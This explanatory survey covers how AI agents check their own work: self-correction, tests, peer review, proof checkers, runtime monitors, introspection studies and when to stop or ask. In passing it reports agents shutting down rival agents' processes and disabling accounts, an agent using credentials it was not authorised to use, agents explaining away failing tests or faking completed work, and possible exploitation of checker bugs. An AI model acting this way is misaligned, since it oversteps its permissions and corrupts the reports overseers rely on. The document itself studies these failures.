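Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often correct their own mistakes as they go. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the partial reasoning of models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, then let them continue. Every model recovered at least some of the time, including those not specially trained to do so, but all except the reasoning model R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

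*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct an error better when it comes from someone else than when it appears in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error reduced this gap by 89.3% on average, without any training. Several reasoning models begin with such a word unprompted. The ordinary conversations used to train other models rarely contain one, which may be why those models seldom stop to correct themselves.

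These results are more hopeful than the early ones, but they concern errors that are easier to catch. When a researcher inserts an error into a problem that the model could otherwise solve, the model already has what it needs to detect the error. An agent that has misread the rule about end times doesn't have a better reading to fall back on, and adding the word "Wait" doesn't give it one.

Tests of self-correction on complete answers have had mixed results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains, particularly on complex tasks. The gains appear with and without outside resources but are steadier with them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that the effect varies with the task, so a single conclusion for all tasks would be misleading. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models and tests whether one more explicit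 revision helps after they have already deliberated. As the paper notes, this doesn't show what reasoning training itself contributes.

Recent evidence on planning is scarcer. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) used VAL, a program that checks plans, on tasks where a model revises a plan for stacking blocks. Precise outside feedback on the remaining errors only occasionally helped the model correct a nearly valid plan. The study also trained a specialist model on the plans VAL accepted, so checking could improve later plans as well as the current one.

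### How a test repeats the mistake

An agent can check finished code by running tests as well as rereading it. Tests show how the program actually behaves. But if the agent misread the request, the same mistake can end up in the tests, because the agent also has to supply each expected result.

In the reservation program, two bookings overlap when each starts before the other ends:

start₁ < end₂ and start₂ < end₁.

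An agent that thinks a booking ending at noon blocks one starting at noon will write ≤ in place of <. It then writes three tests of whether the program accepts a second booking for the same room:

| First booking | Second booking | Agent expects | Project's rule | Patch's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–12:00 | 11:00–13:00 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 10:00–12:00 | 13:00–14:00 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
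| 10:00–12:00 | 12:00–14:00 | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The patch passes all three tests. A hundred more tests like the first two would add no evidence about the misreading, because the right and wrong versions of the code behave identically on them. Testing that the order of the bookings doesn't matter wouldn't help either, since both versions pass that test too. The two versions differ only when one booking ends exactly when another begins, and the agent expects the wrong result in that case.

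The third test can also cause problems later, because it will fail when someone corrects the comparison, making the correction look like the fault. An agent told to keep all the tests passing may then put the error back.

This helps to explain why, in the experiments with staged software features, passing self-written tests barely raised the chance that the work was correct. Writing the tests before seeing the code helps avoid errors that come from the code, but not errors that come from misreading the request. Catching a misreading requires expected results from another source, such as the project's existing tests, examples from the owner or a program that already does the job correctly.

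### A compiler checked against another compiler

A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run, suits this kind of comparison because good compilers already exist. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, reasoning that the agents would solve the wrong problem without a nearly perfect verifier.

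The agents had high-quality test suites written by other people, and at first each agent could pick a different failing test. Running all the tests took a long time, so a quick option let each agent run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could see whether it had broken something. Different agents got different samples. If 16 agents each run an independent 10%, together they cover about 81% of the tests.

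The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel either worked or didn't, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it broke, the agent could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again. When one of 100 suspect files is at fault, halving the set each time finds it in about seven rounds. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, and finding these required another technique.

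Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini set up a system that tested each change automatically and enforced stricter rules against breaking existing code. The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. It still couldn't build every project, and even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with optimisations off. It also used GCC for one stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage was too large. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

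### Reviewers who compute

A reviewer looking at the same work may see no more than the author did, which may be why code review and bug-finding prompts had mixed results in the experiments described earlier.

On the last day of the Fermat project, a Claude agent approved a false statement. Before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Both agents were Claude, so the second review's advantage came from its different method.

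Two other episodes from that day involve nearly the same mathematical mistake, cancelling an operation that can't be cancelled. On a clock face, for example, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6, so two numbers with the same double aren't necessarily equal. In the afternoon, an agent made this kind of mistake while working out a proof, noticed it and redid the calculation. In the evening, an agent that had approved a statement that depended on such a cancellation found the error only after another agent objected. It concluded that its approval had been wrong in two ways and decided to post a correction.

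These cases show that reviews by the same model can work, but not how often. Anthropic published selected excerpts, most of them chosen by Claude, and didn't count the false statements that every reviewer approved. Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement, so the main danger was wasted work, but a team without a proof checker wouldn't have that protection.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger review arrangement, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter decided which findings were new and valid. A team running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. But about half of the team's findings came from parts of the code that the independent agents had not been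 told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of peer review, since the team could also choose where to look and build its own tools.

### When agents agree too easily

Adding reviewers helps less when they all think alike, and ten approvals from such a group may be little better evidence than one. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

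A team can also discuss a question and reach the wrong answer even when its members together have the facts to get it right. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four had favoured the worse option, but individual members had other facts that should have led the group to the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed to share or use what their members knew.

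Agents can also trust a bad source for too long. In a separate experiment, an agent used reports from four scouts to choose between options, such as two routes. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

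More suspicion would help with the lying scout but make it harder for a lone member with a decisive fact to persuade the group. Anthropic therefore warns against raising or lowering trust uniformly. A team can distinguish the two cases by examining the evidence behind each claim. It could require each member to state what it alone knows before any vote, and to attach a source or calculation that others can check.

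Obedience can make an agent less robust when it works in a team. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a test in which one agent was told to accept another's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. Because the agent was explicitly told to comply, the test may measure obedience more than gullibility, but a team's designer can avoid giving such orders.

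### A shared record of the project

Agents in a team need to know what the others have finished and what depends on what. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents duplicated work and lost track of dependencies.

The project succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every statement in a shared graph, linked to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Agents could search the graph for open statements that were ready for work. The graph didn't prevent all duplication. Each proof was in its own file, and about two in five of the theorem statements in those files repeated one from another file word for word.

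*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which a team of 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. One agent led the other 999, and a grader checked the proofs that they submitted to the shared main copy. The run used a third as many output tokens as the original. But the agents also received 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas with proofs from the first project, so they had less to plan and fewer chances to make planning mistakes.

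Sharing files is harder when the parts of the work affect one another. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The 80-agent teams running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Every team's game was bad, so a team's success at proposing and merging changes evidently did not indicate whether its game was enjoyable to play.

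A team can also start with conflicting goals. In another experiment, Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and shut down one another's processes and disabled accounts. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or did not end. A record of who had asked for what would have shown the conflicting goals before the work began.

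### Claims passed upward

In a team with a leader, each helper's result becomes an assumption in someone else's work. If a leader combines 100 results, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The Fermat proof rests on 29,511 theorems, so even a very small rate of unchecked errors would almost certainly have made it invalid.

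Prove2Me checked each proof separately and marked a statement as proved if its proof followed from the smaller statements beneath it. This check can't rule out circular reasoning. If one proof assumes statement B to prove A, and another assumes A to prove B, each proof is valid by itself, but neither statement has been proved. When the platform marked the whole theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, a Claude agent told the team that this status still needed an independent recheck and explained why.

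The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source outside the platform. A day later, it built the whole proof as a single project, set up to fail if the final theorem relied on any unproved step or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside programs then checked the released files. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and ran the entire proof through Lean's proof checker again. Nanoda, a separately written proof checker, also accepted the proof.

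### What a proof checker leaves open

OpenAI's release of mathematics manuscripts shows what can happen without such a check. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company published the manuscripts, covering 372 problems, on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. A sign error in one manuscript had invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

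None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). About 45% of all the manuscripts had it. A formal version of the faulty argument would normally have failed to compile, because the step after the wrong sign wouldn't have followed. Three withdrawals in one day don't show how many other errors remain, and Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's own notice that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

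Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets the numbers be zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would accept no proof of it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. If someone added the condition that *a* equals *b*, the theorem would reduce to the claim that 2*a*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup>, which is easy to prove, and the file could still label it Fermat's Last Theorem.

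Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

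The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it is one line long and a person wrote it. The agents' proof also yields the version of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so a bad definition partway through the proof could not have weakened the result. Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom needed about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked them all carefully, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists.

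The proof checker can also have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent, assuming the underlying set theory is. Its developers also translated it into another programming language to guard against faults in the software that runs it, since the same fault is unlikely to affect both versions.

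In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the worry that an agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

### Choosing a check

The value of a second check depends on which errors it catches that the first missed, so a check that catches fewer errors overall can still add more. Suppose an agent's own tests catch 60 of 100 faulty patches. A reviewer running the same model catches 50, but 45 of those are among the 60, so adding the reviewer raises the total to 65. Tests based on the owner's examples catch only 40, but 25 of those are new, so adding these tests instead raises the total to 85.

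| Check | Cost | What it shares with the work | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | One more pass | The model, the context and the reading of the request | Misreadings and omissions |
| Self-written tests | Writing and running code | The reading of the request | Cases where that reading is wrong |
| Fresh reviewer, same model | A new session | The model's gaps and habits | Errors that the model finds plausible |
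| Reviewer from another model family | A new session with a second model | Some common errors | Shared errors, and behaviour that neither model tests |
| Outside tests or a reference program | Cheap to run, expensive to build | Little | Untested cases, and qualities such as speed |
| Proof checker | High, since every step must be formal | The formal statement | A wrong or weak statement, or a bug in the checker |

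A team can also put too much effort into checking. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes development teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well.

For the reservation patch, the project's existing tests are the obvious place to start because they take almost no effort to run and two of them fail. A reviewer who tries to make a double booking through both the web form and the file import could find the missing part of the plan. If the project's rule about end times isn't written down, only the owner can decide what it is, and a formal proof would be premature before then.

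## Monitoring a system while it runs

A monitor checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. It can catch problems that a check before the work can't reveal and a check afterwards may find too late. For example, a delivery robot that turns into a closed street has to detect the problem while it can still turn back. A monitor can use an agent's running estimate of its own success as a signal, though this is often weak halfway through a task.

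### Comparing expected and observed results

Many monitors work by expectation. Before each action, the system predicts what it should observe afterwards. It then acts, measures the result and compares the two. If *ŷ* is the predicted reading and *y* the actual one, the monitor raises an alarm when

|*y* − *ŷ*| > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that allows for ordinary noise.

Suppose a robot is commanded to drive at 1 metre per second, measures its speed ten times a second, and raises an alarm when a reading differs from the commanded speed by more than a set threshold. If noise alone pushes 5% of readings past the threshold, the robot gets 1,800 false alarms an hour. If it waits for three such readings in a row before raising an alarm, and the errors are independent, the number drops to about four an hour, and the alarm for a real fault comes only 0.2 seconds later. A wet floor would distort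 many successive readings, so in practice there would be more than four.

The coding agent can use the same method. Before sending a test booking through the file import, it can write down that the reservation count should rise by one. If the count stays the same or rises by two, the agent finds the fault before building on the result. Writing the prediction first also makes it harder to explain the result away, as agents did with most of their failing tests in the experiments on staged software features.

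A mismatch between prediction and observation doesn't show which is wrong. Ariane 5's alignment routine was designed for a stationary rocket, so its predictions were wrong once the rocket was in flight. A false belief can also produce a match, as when the coding agent's tests passed because they repeated its misreading of the rule about end times.

### Agents with expectations about themselves

Fifteen driverless vehicles entered the final course of the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race organised by a US defence research agency, and each met a situation it could not handle. Several got stuck on embankments. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) points out that people notice such failures easily because they have expectations about what a vehicle should be doing. Engineers can't list every way a vehicle can fail, so the paper proposes that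 systems generate expectations about their own behaviour and watch for violations.

The Meta-Cognitive Loop is a program that attaches to another system, the host. The host declares its actions, its sensors and what it expects each action to do. The program then notes violations of these expectations, assesses their likely causes and guides the host's response.

One host was a learning program that moved around an 8-by-8 grid to collect a reward. When it steps onto the reward's square from the right, it predicts that its horizontal position will fall by one, its vertical position will stay the same and it will receive a reward. If someone has moved the reward, both position readings match the predictions but no reward arrives. The loop records the missing reward and evaluates two general explanations, a faulty sensor and an outdated model of the grid. If it rates the outdated model as more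 likely, it can make the host explore more or discard what it has learned and start again. If the violation recurs, the loop lowers its confidence rating for that response and tries another, or requests help.

Schmill and colleagues' main hypothesis is that systems fail in a limited number of general ways, however varied the disturbances, so one monitor could serve many hosts. An earlier version linked each violation directly to a response, but one violation can have several explanations, so they added the step of assessing causes.

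In various settings, learners with such a loop outperformed ordinary ones after the reward changed. But the grid is so simple that, as Schmill and colleagues acknowledge, a programmer could have anticipated every problem and written the responses in advance. A simulated Mars rover with seven actions was a harder test. The researchers could block its route or make a sensor malfunction, but the paper reports no results from this test. *Self Monitoring, Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* aims to extend the method to an agent's own reasoning. For example, such an agent might expect its planner to return a route within two seconds and treat a longer delay as a sign of trouble.

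Physical robots can compare several sources of evidence about the same movement. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz built a monitor for the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Some of the monitor's checks compare data that should agree, such as the commanded speed and the speed the sensors measure. Others test whether an action had its usual effect. The researchers recorded the robot in normal operation and used regression, which estimates one quantity from others, to work out the expected result of each check.

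In one demonstration, something covered the robot's depth camera, so the robot perceived obstacles wherever it turned. Its wheels and motion sensors still matched its commands, so only the check on progress towards the destination detected the problem. In another, a simulated gear fault slowed the left wheel and made the robot drift to one side. The comparison of commanded and actual movement detected this fault. Either check alone would have missed one of the faults. After an alarm, the robot runs tests on itself to narrow down the cause.

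Thierauf and Scheutz used the same configuration in all four demonstrations, so they did not tune the monitor to each fault. But they do not report how often it missed faults or raised false alarms, and four staged faults are too few to estimate either rate.

### Monitors that learn to predict failure

It is hard to write down what a camera image should look like when nothing is wrong, so introspective perception uses a learned expectation instead of a written one. A second model receives the same image as the robot's vision system and predicts whether the vision system is about to make a mistake.

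Training this model requires examples of mistakes, which a robot can collect without human labelling if it temporarily carries a better sensor. Suppose a robot estimates distances from two cameras and also measures them with a laser scanner. Image regions where the camera estimates differ from the laser measurements by more than a set amount become examples of failure, and the other regions become examples of success. The model may learn that errors often occur around glass doors and in low sun. Later robots can then use the model without the scanner. However, errors in the scanner's measurements can produce wrong labels. If the laser also passes through a glass door, the training data will label the cameras' mistake as a success.

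Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns images and instructions directly into movements. The policy produces no explicit plan to compare with what actually happens, so a failure detector has to use other inputs. It can use the policy's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. It can also sample several possible next movements from the policy and measure how much they differ.

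If developers have recordings of both successful and failed runs, they can train a detector to tell them apart. Failed runs are scarce and sometimes expensive, so another approach is to train the detector on successes alone and have it raise an alarm at anything unlike them. This can catch kinds of failure that nobody has recorded, but it also flags harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth.

Developers can set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. They run the detector on 99 successful runs that it did not see in training and record the highest alarm score in each. They use the 90th lowest of these scores as the threshold. The score of a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is 10 in 100, or 10%. The calculation assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. The method limits only false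 alarms, so a detector with random scores would meet the same limit and catch about 10% of the failures.

Unfamiliar surroundings break that assumption, yet they are where a warning would be most useful. Valiente and Pilly (2024) argue that agents struggle in new environments partly because they lack competence awareness, a sense of how well they can do a given task. A detector trained in one warehouse needs new tests before anyone relies on it in another.

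### Three signals from a language model

Someone who monitors a language model can ask it whether anything is wrong, examine the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or read its activations. Asking works on any model. The other two methods require more access, and reading activations also requires knowing which pattern to look for.

A model's self-reports can omit a state that is readable from its activations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers induced an internal state in models that represents pain. The state changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still read it from the activations at the point where the answer forms, but the models hardly ever reported it. Only one way of asking drew more reports than the matched controls, by 2.2 percentage points. After training, a model could name the state without error, so the information was available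 for an answer.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found a similar gap. Researchers altered the activations of a Qwen and a Llama model and asked each model whether it had detected a change. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times what it was in unaltered runs, but the models' answers showed less detection.

These results suggest that reading a model's activations is a better way to monitor it than asking it questions, at least when developers know what to look for. A tool trained to recognise a pain state in the activations would not detect that the model had misread a rule about booking times.

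### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

Experiments on introspection test whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted known content into the internal states of Claude models and asked the models about it. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer a request to talk about dust, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

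A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the injected thought and reported the injection before using the word. If it had used the word first, it might have inferred the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones produced garbled or obsessive text. Sometimes it denied an injection that was clearly affecting it. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

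When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. An agent at work gets no notice that a fault may be present, so the 20% success rate achieved with such notice probably overstates how well a monitor based on this ability would work.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary error checking, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word suited the conversation.

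Later experiments reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and traced detection in Gemma3-27B to two groups of internal features. One group responds to the injected pattern and suppresses the other, which would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on different, later parts of the network. This helps explain why models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, commonly "apple".

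Training has a large effect on these rates:

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Trained assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Trained assistant, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The untrained version answers "yes" about equally often whether or not there is something to detect, so its answers are uninformative. The assistant rarely answers "yes" but seems to be right when it does. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals produces many more correct detections and some false alarms. Training models to deny having thoughts may therefore hide some of what they can detect.

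### The dispute over privileged access

A person can know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that without it, a language model's report about itself may be a guess that any observer could make from the same text. In one earlier experiment, a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, but a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the resulting text.

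*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises two objections to the evidence for introspection. The simpler one is that a model may be able to pass a test of introspection without using its internal state. In one study the paper re-examines, models read a false statement, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France. Researchers used the activations to measure whether the model leaned towards its own knowledge or the false statement, and sorted the results into three groups. The models then predicted the correct group 42–54% of the time, while simple classifiers that received only the two names in the statement, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50–57% of the time.

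The comparison is uneven, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models saw 30. It still shows that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' performance, so passing the test is not evidence of privileged access.

Lindsey's experiment avoids this objection because the injection leaves the text unchanged. But Singh and colleagues object that a model in such an experiment may detect only that its state is unusual, not that someone altered it. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases.

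A general tendency to say "yes" could also produce apparent detections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) checks for this in small models by injecting concepts and asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It suggests that larger models may not have the problem. In Lindsey's version of this control, injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter test that asks the model which of several sentences the researchers altered, so saying "yes" to everything doesn't help.

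*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that such reports can be introspective. The study kept the visible text fixed while moving the injection between positions, and found internal components that affect both whether the model reports a change and where it reports it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that the effect persists when researchers remove the injected pattern before asking about it. These results link the model's reports to its internal state, but they don't settle whether the model represents that state as its own, because, as Singh and colleagues argue, a simple rule that responds to unusually large activations would also detect injections. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

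A monitor that only detects unusual states can still be useful. The bigger problem is that many failures involve nothing unusual. A coding agent that has misread the rule about end times is probably in much the same state as one that has read it correctly, because nobody has injected anything and the mistaken rule fits the rest of its work. If an outside model can judge the text equally well, developers may do better to use one, since it won't necessarily share the agent's mistake.

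### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5% of an agent's runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs. In 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, or about 32%. Good runs are so common that a tenth of them outnumber nearly all of the failures. In general, if a share *b* of runs fail, and the monitor flags a share *h* of the failures and a share *f* of the good runs, the share of alarms that are correct is

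*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms much more than catching the last few failures does. If the monitor caught every failure, 34% of its alarms would be correct. If it instead flagged only 1% of good runs, 83% would be correct. The original monitor's alarms are less reliable when failures are rarer. If 1% of runs fail, only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

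The monitor in the table is still useful. Someone who inspects only the 140 flagged runs will find 45 of the 50 failures with about a seventh of the work of inspecting every run. A run without an alarm has a 99.4% chance of being good, compared with 95% for an unmonitored run.

Monitoring every step makes a false alarm more likely over a whole run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful 50-step run is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. If 5% of runs fail and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, only about 11% of the runs it flags will be failures. Developers should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per step.

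The same arithmetic applies to the introspection results. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%. If failures behaved like injected concepts, a monitor that caught 20% of them and had a 3% false alarm rate would be right in only 26% of its alarms. If it had no false alarms, every alarm would be correct, but it would still miss 80% of failures. For the version of Gemma with its refusals removed, about 32% of alarms would be correct, the same as for the monitor in the table.

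### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo driverless taxis repeatedly entered closed construction zones on US freeways in 2026. The public record only partly establishes whether the cars failed to recognise the closures, which would be a failure of monitoring, or recognised them and drove in anyway, which would be a failure of control.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, is clearest about six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Each time, Waymo's cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. This does not establish whether the cars recognised the construction once they were inside. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April.

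On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off a lane (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that put too much priority on avoiding other hazards could enter a zone even if it had recognised it. The recall doesn't give a cause for each incident. The update that Waymo began installing on 16 June was meant both to detect when a car is in such a zone and to keep it from entering one (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026).

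More incidents followed on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day, when another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

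Waymo then filed two more recalls. One covers cars that may "inadvertently enter and continue driving" in a closed freeway lane, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this problem and was still developing a remedy. It is unclear from these accounts whether the cars recognised the November closure or whether any onboard monitor raised an alarm. Before it reopens the freeways, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones.

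## Deciding to stop, ask or continue

Noticing a problem helps only if the system then does something different. According to *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI investigated an incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent had acknowledged that it might not be authorised to use some exposed credentials, but the activity continued.

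An agent that meets an obstacle has five options:

| Option | When it fits | Example from the reservation program |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The doubt is small, or mistakes are easy to undo | Edit the web form on a test copy |
| Gather information | The answer is somewhere the agent can look | Read the project's tests to find the rule about end times |
| Ask | Only a person knows the answer, and the agent can finish once it has it | Ask the owner what the rule is |
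| Hand over | The remaining work needs authority or skill that the agent lacks | Leave the conversion of the live database to the owner |
| Abandon | Nobody can complete the task as stated | Report that the file to import doesn't exist |

Whether to guess or ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as does whether to attempt a task. If a guess has a chance *p* of being right and a wrong guess causes a loss *L*, the average loss from guessing is (1 − *p*)*L*, and the system should ask when a question would cause a smaller loss. Suppose the coding agent is 70% sure of the rule about end times, a wrong guess would take up 50 minutes of the owner's time, and a question would take up 5. Guessing then takes up 15 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If it is 95% sure, the average falls to 2.5 minutes and it should continue. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely even if it makes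 this comparison correctly.

### Recognising a blocked task and acting on it

Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent that recognises an obstacle also responds correctly. They took feasible tasks from two benchmarks, one of command-line work and one of customer service for a simulated shop, and altered copies so that they could not be properly completed. Some copies lacked something the task needed. One, for example, asked for eleven lost records when only five had existed. Others had conflicting requirements. A third group, called traps, had obstacles that the agent could discover only after starting, such as an order that belonged to another customer. The researchers also tested agents on the original tasks to detect needless refusals.

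The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, could score on four levels for each blocked task:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| M0 | Identify the obstacle |
| M1 | Don't fabricate a completed result |
| M2 | Formally abandon the task |
| M3 | Abandon it for the right reason |

To be fully correct, a response had to meet all four requirements, and the agent had to record the abandonment itself. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84%) but gave a fully correct response in only 26 (41%). In the other 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle, it failed at least one later requirement.

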